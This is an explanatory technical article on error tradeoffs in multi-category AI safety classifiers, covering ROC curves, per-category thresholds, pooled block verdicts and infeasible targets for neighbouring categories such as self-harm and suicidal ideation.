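# Whether multi-category AI safety classifiers face unavoidable tradeoffs between harm categories

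## How a safety classifier scores harm categories and counts its errors

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless under a written policy. The policy usually names many harm categories, such as weapons, self-harm and hate speech, each with its own rule for what counts. The question is whether one classifier can keep its errors below a chosen limit in every category at once, or whether reducing errors in one category must increase them in another.

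Companies run these classifiers, also called guardrails or guard models, on social platforms and around chatbots. Around a chatbot, a classifier checks the user's prompt, the chatbot's response or both. Chatbots are themselves trained to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, lists classifiers among the safeguards that make jailbreaks much harder.

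### From a prompt to a verdict

A safety classifier starts with a policy that defines the harm categories, and its scores depend heavily on where the policy's writers draw the borders between them. In its moderation guide for developers, OpenAI puts hatred of people for their race, religion or disability under "hate", and hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, under "harassment". Its "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit illegal acts, and even a phrase like "how to shoplift" qualifies.

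DuoGuard, a small open classifier, illustrates the remaining steps. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation of *DuoGuard*, the model computes a separate probability for each of 12 categories. Suppose a prompt asks how to slip sleeping pills into a flatmate's drink, and the model computes probabilities of 0.83 for violent crimes, 0.31 for specialized advice, 0.12 for suicide and self-harm, and nearly zero for the other nine. The software flags every category whose probability is strictly above a threshold, 0.5 by default, so it flags only violent crimes. It then reaches a verdict, the single decision to block or allow the text. A text passes only if no category is flagged, so this prompt fails.

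Operators can respond to the scores with milder actions than blocking. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, for example by sending doubtful text to a human reviewer.

### Three forms of output

DuoGuard is a multi-label classifier, which means it gives an independent yes or no for each category and can flag one text in several categories. OpenAI's moderation service works the same way. It returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag.

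A single-label classifier has to pick one category. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard model of this kind with 28 categories in nine groups. The first token the model generates (a token is a word or a piece of one) names a category, and the probability of that token serves as the model's confidence. The operator can set a different threshold for each category, and the text counts as unsafe only if the confidence reaches the threshold for the named category. In their own benchmark tests, Alibaba's researchers used the same threshold for every category, 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. The probabilities of all the category tokens add up to one, so if a prompt asks for both a bomb recipe and a computer virus, the model may split the probability between two categories.

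Some classifiers output only "block" or "allow". *SingGuard* (Ant Group, 2026) presents a model that takes the written policy as part of its input. Its default policy has 27 categories in eight groups, one of which is for benign content. In hybrid mode, the model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and stops there if it is confident, so an "unsafe" result at that stage doesn't identify which rule the text broke. In fast mode, it also names the category, so the operator has some choice over the form of the output.

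### Counting errors in one category

In this example, 1,000 of 100,000 texts belong to a single category, requests for help with weapons. That share, 1 percent, is the category's base rate. The counts below are invented and show how a classifier might label the texts at three thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 950 | 800 | 600 |
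| Harmful texts missed | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 3,960 | 990 | 198 |
| Harmless texts passed | 95,040 | 98,010 | 98,802 |
| False negative rate | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 19% | 45% | 75% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 200 of the 1,000 harmful texts, a false negative rate of 20 percent. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 1 percent. "Harmless" means harmless in this category, so a text full of racial abuse counts among the 99,000 if it has nothing to do with weapons.

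Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, which here is 800 of 1,790, or 45 percent. More than half of the flags are wrong, even with a false positive rate of 1 percent, because harmless texts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. The same two error rates would give a precision of 90 percent on a forum where one text in ten was a weapons request. The false positive and false negative rates don't change merely because harmful texts become rarer or more common, which is a good reason to state a per-category error target as a ceiling on each.

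Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the misses from 200 to 50 but quadruples the number of harmless texts flagged. Raising it to 0.8 increases the misses and flags fewer harmless texts. A lower threshold can only add flags, and some of the added flags will be for harmless texts unless the score perfectly separates harmful from harmless texts.

The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate (also called recall), which is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The table gives three points on the curve, with true positive rates of 60, 80 and 95 percent at false positive rates of 0.2, 1 and 4 percent. Suppose an operator wants at most 0.5 percent false positives and at most 10 percent misses. No threshold meets both limits, because thresholds of 0.5 and below produce at least 1 percent false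 positives and thresholds above 0.5 miss at least 20 percent of harmful texts. The operator needs a better score, with a higher ROC curve.

Real classifiers show the same tradeoff. Alibaba's researchers tested Qwen3Guard, another guard model, at its "loose" and "strict" settings and reported F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and recall. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the strict setting raised the score on one set of prompts, S-Eval, from 72.7 to 86.6, but lowered it on another, ToxicChat, from 81.3 to 63.7. A stricter setting catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Whether this raises or lowers F1 probably depends on how many of each the test set contains and how its makers labelled them.

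A score can put texts in the right order and still be wrong as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among texts with score *s*, a share *s* is harmful, so that 70 percent of the texts scored 0.7 break the rule. The classifier in the table is badly calibrated. Of the 992 texts it scores between 0.5 and 0.8, only 200, or 20 percent, are harmful, while a calibrated classifier would have between 50 and 80 percent. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which announced the company's current classifier in 2024, describes its scores as calibrated in this sense. According to the developer guide, custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. The usual kind of recalibration changes the scores but not their order, so the ROC curve stays the same.

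All of this happens within one category. If hate speech has its own score, threshold and flag, moving the weapons threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 doesn't change the hate-speech counts. A cross-category tradeoff exists when lowering an error rate in one category forces an error rate in another to rise. Whether a classifier can meet its targets in every category depends on these cross-category tradeoffs, which no single category's ROC curve can show. The verdict does combine the flags from all categories, so a false alarm in any one of them is enough to block the text.

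### Why each category has its own target

A missed request for help with a biological weapon could, in the worst case, contribute to mass death, while a missed insult may upset someone, so it would be odd to tolerate the same false negative rate for both.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the thresholds can lie. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful text in some category and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a calibrated score gives a text probability *s* of being harmful, allowing it costs *sM* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *s*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

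*s* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If missing a weapons request is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, the classifier should flag every request that scores above 0.01. If missing an insult is a third as bad as wrongly blocking a joke, the threshold should be 0.75. Hardly anyone can justify a specific value of *M* for a biological weapon, so setting maximum rates for the two errors is a more practical way to express the same judgment.

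The harm done by a wrongful block varies too. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company handles such requests. A first filter screens all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some benign work. It allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, an activity that skews toward defenders. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique, even though some people have innocent reasons for it. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false positive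 does less harm than it would if the user got nothing.

A classifier's targets depend on who will read the text as well as its subject. OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods for users it believes are under 18. Those limits apply to GPT-6 Astra's own responses, but a classifier that screens texts for teenagers would also need different targets because of its readers' age.

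### What platforms and developers publish

Error figures for each harm category are hard to find. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The Commission says a common template introduced in 2025 also lets anyone compare the volume of moderation decisions by kind of content, such as scams or the protection of minors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. It describes a requirement to report accuracy, precision and recall overall and by language, but mentions no requirement to report them by harm category.

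Even overall figures such as accuracy can mislead. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, so if 1 percent of texts are harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent and a recall of 52 percent. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy for its moderation of users' content and a recall of 0.15 percent. Unless that recall figure is an error or YouTube calculates it differently, its tools missed nearly all the harmful content.

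AI laboratories' system cards do report results by harm category, but mostly for the chatbot rather than the classifier around it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards off, on prompts from 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of the harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones. For child safety, the harmless response rate was 99.90 percent, again with no refusals of benign prompts. Claude Opus 5, the model's immediate predecessor, had an overall rate of 96.34 percent. The overall averages alone would not show that most of the gap between the two models came from a single area, illegal substances.

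OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score for each of the moderation service's 13 categories, based on tests with public text data from the time of the model's release in September 2024. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precision changes as lowering the threshold raises recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

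That spread partly reflects how common each category is, as well as the classifier's skill. A classifier that scored texts at random would get an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the base rate, so chance performance is lower for rare categories. The document lists no base rates. The area also covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show the false positive and false negative rates at any one of them. An operator with a maximum acceptable rate for each type of error would still have to run the classifier on labelled texts and count the errors in each category.

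## When separate error targets can all be met

Suppose a classifier meets its error target for weapons content but misses too much hate speech. Whether the operator can make it catch enough hate speech while still meeting the weapons target depends on which combinations of error rates are possible.

### Feasible regions and two kinds of tradeoff

A classifier for *m* harm categories has 2*m* error rates, a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each category. The feasible region is the set of all combinations of these rates that some classifier can reach under stated conditions. The region is smaller when the conditions allow only models that a company could train this year on its own data than when they allow any conceivable rule that takes a text as input.

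Suppose some classifier could lower one of the two current hate-speech error rates without raising the other. There is a cross-category tradeoff if every classifier with these improved rates has a higher error rate in some other category. Requiring that the other hate-speech rate not rise excludes the ordinary tradeoff along a single ROC curve.

A fundamental tradeoff is a cross-category tradeoff that remains even with unlimited data, model size and computing power, when the inputs, labels and form of the decision are fixed. A contingent tradeoff is one that a larger model, better training or more and better data would remove. If reducing errors on weapons increases errors on hate speech only because the model is small, a larger model lets the operator reduce both. If the tradeoff is fundamental, the operator has to relax a target or change the inputs, the policy or the form of the decision.

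Whether a tradeoff is unavoidable depends on the classifier's inputs. A classifier that reads one message can't separate a joke between friends from a threat to a stranger as well as one that reads the whole conversation. Adding the conversation enlarges the feasible region of error rates, so a tradeoff that was unavoidable for single messages may disappear.

### The best that one category can do alone

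Even an unlimited classifier makes errors, because the same words can be harmful from one sender and harmless from another. Suppose a policy forbids people who mean to hurt someone from requesting help with explosives, and the classifier can distinguish only four kinds of prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Share of harmful texts | Share of harmless texts | Likelihood ratio |
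|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for instructions for building a bomb | 70% | 0.1% | 700 |
| Asks how a particular explosive works | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Asks another chemistry question | 8% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Anything else | 2% | 77.9% | 0.03 |

The likelihood ratio for a kind of text is the share of harmful texts that are of that kind divided by the share of harmless texts that are. For each percentage point of false positives, flagging questions about explosives catches 10 percentage points of the harmful texts, while flagging other chemistry questions catches only 0.4. With a ceiling on false positives, the best rule therefore flags the kinds with the highest ratios first and stops when it reaches the ceiling. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, for statistical tests in general, that no other rule within the same ceiling does better, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

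If the ceiling on false positives is 1 percent, flagging every request for bomb instructions uses 0.1 percentage points and leaves 0.9. Flagging every question about explosives would use 2, so the classifier flags a random 45 percent of them. It catches 79 percent of the harmful texts (70 from the bomb requests and 9 from the explosives questions) and misses 21 percent.

Real texts come in far more than four kinds, but the same rule applies. If a text has probability *s* of being harmful and the category's base rate is *π*, the likelihood ratio is

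*s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *π*) / *π*,

which rises with *s*. The best classifier for a category therefore applies a threshold to the true probability of harm, with a coin flip for texts exactly at the threshold where necessary. Moving the ceiling from 0 to 100 percent traces the best ROC curve that the inputs allow. The pairs of error rates on this curve, together with all the worse pairs that a classifier could reach by guessing or by giving wrong answers on purpose, make up the category's ROC region.

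In this example, no classifier with these inputs, however large, can keep false positives to at most 1 percent and misses to at most 10 percent. Other categories do not cause this failure, so a missed target is not evidence of a cross-category tradeoff.

The usual formulation of the problem obscures the possibility that no classifier meets the targets. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) states the two-class version as minimizing one error rate while keeping the other below a ceiling. When the ceiling is on false positives, this problem always has a solution, because a classifier that never flags anything meets any ceiling. A per-category error target sets ceilings on both false positives and false negatives, so a solution is not guaranteed.

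### Why separate outputs don't compete

Give each category its own yes or no output, and put no limit on the model or the data. The feasible region is then the product of the categories' own ROC regions:

*F* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₘ.

An operator can choose any reachable pair of error rates for each harm category, such as weapons or hate speech, and a single classifier can achieve them all. The proof is short and has two parts.

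No classifier's error rates can fall outside the product of the per-category ROC regions. In any classifier for all *m* categories, the weapons output is itself a yes-or-no rule for weapons, so its two error rates lie in the weapons ROC region. The same is true for every other category.

Conversely, some classifier reaches every point inside the product. Choose one pair of error rates from each region. By the definition of the region, some rule *d*ᵢ reaches the pair chosen for category *i*. Now build a classifier that runs all *m* rules on the text *x* and returns all *m* answers:

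*D*(*x*) = (*d*₁(*x*), *d*₂(*x*), …, *d*ₘ(*x*)).

Let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the text is harmful in category *i* and 0 if it isn't. The false positive rate in category *i* is P(*d*ᵢ(*x*) = 1 | *Y*ᵢ = 0), and the false negative rate is P(*d*ᵢ(*x*) = 0 | *Y*ᵢ = 1). Neither rate depends on any other category's rule. For example, replacing the hate-speech rule doesn't change either weapons rate. *D* therefore achieves all the chosen pairs of error rates at once.

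An operator can therefore meet all the targets at once if each one is reachable in its own category. As in the proof, they can do this by running a separate model for each category, which takes up to *m* times as much computation.

Research on multi-label classification has a similar result. In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) consider a classifier that can be any function of its input and has to minimize the average share of labels it gets wrong. This classifier needs only each label's own probability, and information about how the labels depend on each other doesn't improve it. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) makes the same point and adds that it holds whether or not the labels are independent. The product result extends this from one average to every combination of ceilings.

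The proof needs four premises, and real classifiers can violate each of them.

| Premise | Typical violation | Section that drops the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Each category has its own yes or no output | One verdict, or one exclusive label, for all categories | When one verdict or one label must serve every category |
| Each target concerns a single category | A demand for equal error rates across categories | What the fairness impossibility theorems imply for harm categories |
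| The model can compute any rule | A model too small to hold all *m* rules | Limited model capacity and conflicting gradients |
| The developer has unlimited, correctly labelled data | Rare harms, or annotators who disagree | Scarce examples and inconsistent labels |

### Texts that are both a threat and hate speech

The result holds even when categories overlap, because the proof doesn't depend on how the labels relate to one another. If most threats on a platform are also hate speech, a classifier can still be strict about threats and lenient about hate speech. With a threshold of 0.2 for threats and 0.9 for hate speech, it will flag many overlapping texts as threats only. A user may find that odd, but the operator gets the error rates that each threshold gives on its own.

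Overlap does change the chance of being right about both categories at once. Dembczyński and colleagues work through a case in which each of two labels applies with probability 0.90. For example, suppose a classifier flags a message about a religious group as both a threat and hate speech, and each flag has a 0.90 probability of being right. The writer might not be serious about the violence, and the nickname in the message might refer to a football club. If these two doubts are unrelated, both flags are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the only doubt is instead whether the message quotes a novel, which would make it neither a threat nor hate speech, the flags are right or wrong together, and both are right with probability 0.90. In either case, the classifier is right about each category 90 percent of the time.

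The relevant link between the labels is their conditional dependence, which is the dependence that remains once the text is known. It can differ a lot from the overlap in the data as a whole. For example, threats and hate speech may often occur together on a platform even though, for any particular message, uncertainty about whether it is a threat is unrelated to uncertainty about whether it is hate speech.

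An operator who wants every label to be right on as many texts as possible may have to accept lower accuracy in an individual category. Suppose a message in slang has a 40 percent chance of being only a threat, a 35 percent chance of being only hate speech, and a 25 percent chance of being both. It is then 65 percent likely to be a threat and 60 percent likely to be hate speech, so the best answer for each category is to flag it. But flagging both gets both labels right only 25 percent of the time. Flagging the message only as a threat gets both right 40 percent of the time, but lowers accuracy on hate speech from 60 to 40 percent.

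This conflict doesn't contradict the product result, because requiring every label to be right spans categories and so violates the second premise. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that the same answers serve both aims if the labels are conditionally independent, or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least one half. Outside those cases, a classifier that makes the best choice label by label can fall almost 50 percentage points short of the best possible rate of fully correct answers. With ten labels, a classifier built for fully correct answers can have an average error per label almost 67 points above the minimum. These are worst cases over all possible probabilities, and the gaps may be much smaller on ordinary moderation data.

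### Being right on every policy at once

Some published scores, usually called exact match, measure only this joint success. OpenAI used such a measure for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models it released in October 2025. A developer gives the model a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about the policy before it labels the text (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In its test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels for every policy (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025).

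The larger model got 46.3 percent of texts right by this measure, and the smaller one got 43.6 percent. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool OpenAI based the approach on, got 52.2 percent. A general-purpose model, gpt-5-thinking, got 43.2 percent, and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI made the safeguard versions from got about 32 percent.

The model could score below 50 percent even if the policies didn't interfere with each other. If it were right on each of ten policies 92.6 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right on all ten about 46 percent of the time (0.926¹⁰). Under the same assumptions, raising the accuracy on each policy to 93.7 percent would match Safety Reasoner's 52.2 percent.

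The errors may well not be independent. If they all fell on the same texts, the model would get 92.6 percent of texts fully correct. If no text had more than one error, 10 × 7.4 = 74 percent of texts would have an error, and only 26 percent would be fully correct. So the same accuracy on each policy is compatible with any joint score from 26 to 92.6 percent. This follows from a general result by Dembczyński and colleagues, who proved that the share of texts with any error lies between the average error per label and that average multiplied by the number of labels.

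OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of policies or the error rates for each one. The table lists the average accuracies per policy that would fit a joint score of 46.3 percent, found by applying the bound in reverse. The column for independent errors is based on the assumption that all policies are equally hard.

| Number of policies | Accuracy per policy if errors are independent | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
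|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 46.3% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 46.3% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 46.3% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 46.3% | 97.3% |

The score alone therefore doesn't establish a tradeoff. A classifier could score 46.3 percent whether it did as well as possible on every policy separately or its policies competed for capacity in a small model. To find a tradeoff, someone would have to improve results on one policy and check whether results on the others got worse.

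A longer policy also does not have to lower the joint score. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models that check records of AI agents' actions against policies of 1 to 100 rules. Its 8-billion-parameter model named exactly the right set of broken rules for 77.1 percent of all records and for 77.2 percent of those checked against policies of 51 to 100 rules. If every rule carried the same independent risk of error, the score would have fallen sharply as the policies grew. Most rules in a long policy are probably easy to dismiss for any given record.

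The joint score also depends on how much of the test set is harmless. Half of the 1,000 records broke no rule, and the accuracy and recall figures imply that the model correctly cleared 484 of those 500. That leaves 287 exact matches among the 500 records that did break a rule, or 57 percent. The same model would have a much higher joint score on traffic that was almost entirely harmless.

Asking a model about rules together and then separately is a more direct check on whether the rules interfere with one another. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other models this way in *SafePyramid*. At the easiest level of their benchmark, each policy has 16.1 rules on average, and a model can judge each rule without reference to the rest. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found exactly the right set of broken rules in 38.6 percent of cases when it read the whole policy at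 once, and in 46.5 percent when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and combined the answers.

Asking about one rule at a time is the construction from the proof, which has a separate yes-or-no rule for each category. The same model did better that way, so an operator could pay for more computing to avoid part of the loss from checking all the rules at once. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did worse with one rule at a time, falling from 54.0 to 47.8 percent. Having all the rules together may have helped it, but the two runs don't cover exactly the same conversations because the researchers left out cases in which a model refused to answer.

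The gap was far larger at the next level, where some rules make exceptions to others or add conditions to them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 2.0 percent at this level when given the whole policy and 42.3 percent when given one rule at a time. Some of that gain came because the researchers had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule.

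## When one verdict or one label must serve every category

If each harm category has its own yes or no output, an operator can meet every target that is reachable on its own at the same time. But many products make a single decision to block or allow a text, or have the classifier pick one category from a list. A shared decision can rule out targets that each category could meet alone, and a better model doesn't remove this problem as long as it still makes mistakes.

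### How false positives add up in one verdict

Suppose the verdict blocks a text whenever any category flags it. Let *α*ᵢ be the share of wholly harmless texts (harmless in every category) that category *i* flags, and let *α* be the share that the verdict blocks. Then

max(*α*₁, …, *α*ₘ) ≤ *α* ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₘ.

The verdict blocks at least as many harmless texts as the category with the most false alarms. It blocks exactly that many if the other categories' false alarms all fall on those same texts, and it blocks the sum of every category's false alarms if no harmless text sets off two categories. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves these bounds for guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

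If each of ten categories wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, the verdict therefore blocks between 1 and 10 percent of them. If the false alarms are independent, a harmless text gets past all ten categories with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so the verdict blocks 9.6 percent. To keep wrongful blocks to 1 percent, the operator would have to hold each category's false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent. Assuming independence may overstate the number of wrongful blocks, since one scene from a crime novel can set off the flags for violence, weapons and self-harm together.

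Current guard models make enough mistakes for this to matter. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them on a benchmark that includes prompts disguised to get past guardrails. PolyGuard-8B, which the paper singles out for keeping both error rates low on prompts, missed 9.58 percent of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11 percent of the safe ones. Ten independent categories that each wrongly flagged about 0.95 percent of safe prompts would together produce the same false positive rate.

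Pooling also helps catch harmful texts, because the verdict blocks a weapons request that the weapons score misses if any other category flags it. Suppose the threat and hate speech categories miss 20 and 30 percent, respectively, of texts that are both threats and hate speech. By Ray's bounds, the verdict misses at most 20 percent of these texts, and it misses 6 percent if the errors are independent. Even false alarms help a little. Nine other categories with independent false positive rates of 1 percent would block 8.6 percent of the weapons requests that the weapons score missed. Those blocks would be correct, though a log of the flags would record the wrong category.

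### Dividing a false positive budget

A user whose harmless question gets no answer doesn't care which category caused the block, so an operator may well set one ceiling on all wrongful blocks, say 1 percent of harmless texts. Lowering the weapons threshold catches more weapons requests but also blocks more harmless texts. Once wrongful blocks reach the ceiling, the operator can lower the weapons threshold further only by raising another category's threshold and missing more harmful texts there.

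The best way to divide the budget follows from a short calculation. Let *h*ᵢ(*α*ᵢ) be the height of category *i*'s ROC curve, which is the share of its harmful texts that the classifier catches at false positive rate *α*ᵢ. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of its misses, which grows with the number of harmful texts in the category and with the damage each one does. If false alarms rarely coincide, the verdict's false positive rate is close to the sum of the *α*ᵢ. With a total budget *T*, the operator has to minimize

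*w*₁(1 − *h*₁(*α*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ(1 − *h*ₘ(*α*ₘ)), subject to *α*₁ + … + *α*ₘ = *T*.

If moving a sliver of budget from hate speech to weapons reduced this total, the division wasn't the best one. At the best division no such move helps, so the weighted slopes of the ROC curves are equal:

*w*₁*h*₁′(*α*₁) = *w*₂*h*₂′(*α*₂) = … = *λ*.

The slope *h*ᵢ′ is the number of extra percentage points of harmful texts caught for each extra percentage point of false positives. The best ROC curves flatten as the false positive rate rises, so dividing the budget to make the weighted slopes equal gives the minimum. A category whose weighted slope starts below *λ* gets no budget.

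This condition agrees with the earlier rule for a single category, which compared the loss *M* from a miss with the loss *B* from a wrongful block. The slope of the best ROC curve at a threshold is the likelihood ratio there, so for a rare category with loss *M*ᵢ per miss, the condition means blocking every text whose calibrated score exceeds *λ* / (*λ* + *M*ᵢ). This is the earlier formula with *λ* in place of *B*, so a fixed budget assigns the same loss *λ* to a wrongful block in every category. If the operator adds a category without enlarging the budget, *λ* rises, and so do the thresholds and miss rates of the existing categories.

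Statisticians met the same problem when they tested many hypotheses within one allowance for false positives. Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, solved it for normally distributed scores. Translated to moderation, harmless texts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful texts in category *i* have scores with mean *ξ*ᵢ and the same spread. The larger the separation *ξ*ᵢ, the easier the category. With equal weights, the best threshold for each category is

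*ξ*ᵢ/2 + *c*/*ξ*ᵢ,

where *c* is the same number for every category and the operator adjusts it until the false positives use up the budget. The likelihood ratio at this threshold is *e*ᶜ whatever the separation, so the slopes are equal. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) traces the formula to a theory that Spjøtvoll published in 1972.

Suppose weapons requests have a separation of 3, hate speech has a separation of 2, and the budget is 1 percent. The table shows three ways to divide the budget. The last column gives the weight of hate-speech misses, relative to weapons misses, at which each division is best.

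| Budget for weapons | Budget for hate speech | Weapons requests missed | Hate speech missed | Relative weight of hate-speech misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 26% | 86% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 34% | 72% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 54% | 64% | 7.7 |

With equal weights, the formula gives 0.52 percent to weapons and 0.48 percent to hate speech, so the easier category gets slightly more of the budget. Moving from an even split to 0.9 percent for hate speech, the harder category, cuts its miss rate by about 7 percentage points but raises the miss rate for weapons requests by 20 points. An operator should do this only if hate-speech misses carry nearly eight times the weight of weapons misses.

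An even split is almost as good as this optimum. More generally, Wasserman and Roeder found that weighted tests are robust to badly chosen weights, which should reassure operators who can only guess how bad a miss is.

Limits on the miss rates can make the shared false positive budget impossible to meet. Missing at most 40 percent of weapons requests requires a false positive rate of 0.30 percent, and missing at most 65 percent of hate speech requires 0.85 percent. Either target alone fits within the 1 percent budget. Together they need 1.15 percent if no harmless text is flagged for both categories, and nearly as much if the false alarms are independent. Both targets would fit only if enough of the false alarms fell on the same harmless texts.

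A better model makes the miss rates far lower, but the operator still has to trade one category against the other. If both separations rise by 1, to 4 and 3, an even split misses 8 percent of weapons requests and 34 percent of hate speech. Giving hate speech 0.9 percent changes those rates to 18 and 26 percent.

The verdict doesn't have to block whenever one category flags, and an unlimited classifier could combine the evidence more cleverly. Let *L*ᵢ(*x*) be the likelihood of text *x* among harmful texts of category *i*, divided by its likelihood among wholly harmless texts. The same reasoning as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best verdict blocks when

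*w*₁*L*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*L*ₘ(*x*) > *λ*.

This rule can block a text that looks somewhat suspicious in three categories even though no single score is high. It still contains the weights, and changing them generally changes which texts it blocks. The tradeoff disappears if the model separates harmful from harmless texts perfectly, or if the same texts rank highest in every category. Otherwise, the tradeoff is fundamental, given the inputs and the ceiling on wrongful blocks.

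### One label for each text

Tian and Feng analyse single-label classifiers on the assumption that every text truly belongs to exactly one class. In moderation, the classes are the harm categories plus "harmless". Let *R*ₖ be the share of texts in class *k* that receive any other label. In their multi-class Neyman–Pearson problem, the aim is to minimize

*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*_K*R*_K

while keeping *R*ₖ at or below a ceiling *u*ₖ in each class that has one.

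As in the two-class problem, a classifier can always meet a ceiling on misses for one category. Labelling every text "weapons" misses no weapons texts, but it misses all the hate speech. If hate speech has a ceiling too, the two requirements can conflict, and there may be no classifier that meets both.

This can happen with neighbouring categories. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental health AI, includes a flagging policy that treats self-harm and suicidal ideation as related but different. People often harm themselves to cope with emotional pain, without intending to die. A message that says only "I hurt myself again last night" may not reveal whether the writer wants to die.

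Suppose 40 percent of self-harm texts and 40 percent of suicidal ideation texts can't be told apart, and the classifier labels all other texts correctly. If it labels a share *q* of the ambiguous texts "self-harm" and the rest "suicidal ideation", it misses 40 × (1 − *q*) percent of the self-harm texts and 40 × *q* percent of the suicidal ideation texts. These miss rates add up to 40 percent for any *q*, and to more if the classifier labels some ambiguous texts "harmless". It therefore can't keep both rates at or below 10 percent, but it can reach 20 and 20, 10 and 30, or 0 and 40. Only further context about the user could lower the total, because the texts would be just as ambiguous to a larger model.

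Tian and Feng's method can detect impossible targets of this kind. It attaches a penalty *λ*ₖ ≥ 0 to each ceiling and looks at the penalized total

*F* = Σ *w*ₖ*R*ₖ + Σ *λ*ₖ(*R*ₖ − *u*ₖ).

For fixed penalties, the best classifier picks the class with the largest value of (*w*ₖ + *λ*ₖ) P(*k* | *x*) / *π*ₖ, where *π*ₖ is the class's share of all texts and *λ*ₖ is zero for a class without a ceiling. The resulting minimum of *F* is written *G*(*λ*). A classifier that meets every ceiling has no positive penalty terms, so its *F* cannot exceed its weighted error, which is at most 1 if the weights add up to 1. *G*(*λ*) therefore cannot exceed 1 when the targets are feasible, so any set of penalties that makes *G* greater than 1 proves that the targets are infeasible. Finding the penalties that maximize *G* is called the dual problem.

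In the self-harm example, give the two categories weights of ½, ceilings of 10 percent and the same penalty *λ*. The smallest possible sum of the miss rates is 0.4, so

*G* = (½ + *λ*) × 0.4 − 0.2*λ* = 0.2 + 0.2*λ*.

This exceeds 1 once *λ* is above 4 and grows without limit as *λ* increases, so the targets are infeasible. With ceilings of 20 percent, *G* stays at 0.2 however large *λ* becomes.

The test needs good estimates of the class probabilities. Tian and Feng prove that if these estimates become accurate as the amount of data grows, and a condition called strong duality holds, the chance of recognizing infeasible targets approaches 1. Strong duality means that the largest value of *G* equals the smallest weighted error of any classifier that meets the ceilings. If no classifier meets them, it means that *G* is unbounded. Tian and Feng say this condition is hard to check in general.

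Suppose instead that all the ambiguous texts in the example are the same message. A deterministic classifier must give every copy the same label, so it misses 40 percent of one category and can't meet ceilings of 20 percent. The test doesn't detect this, because *G* still never rises above 0.2. Choosing the label for that message at random makes the targets reachable again, but identical messages can then get different labels.

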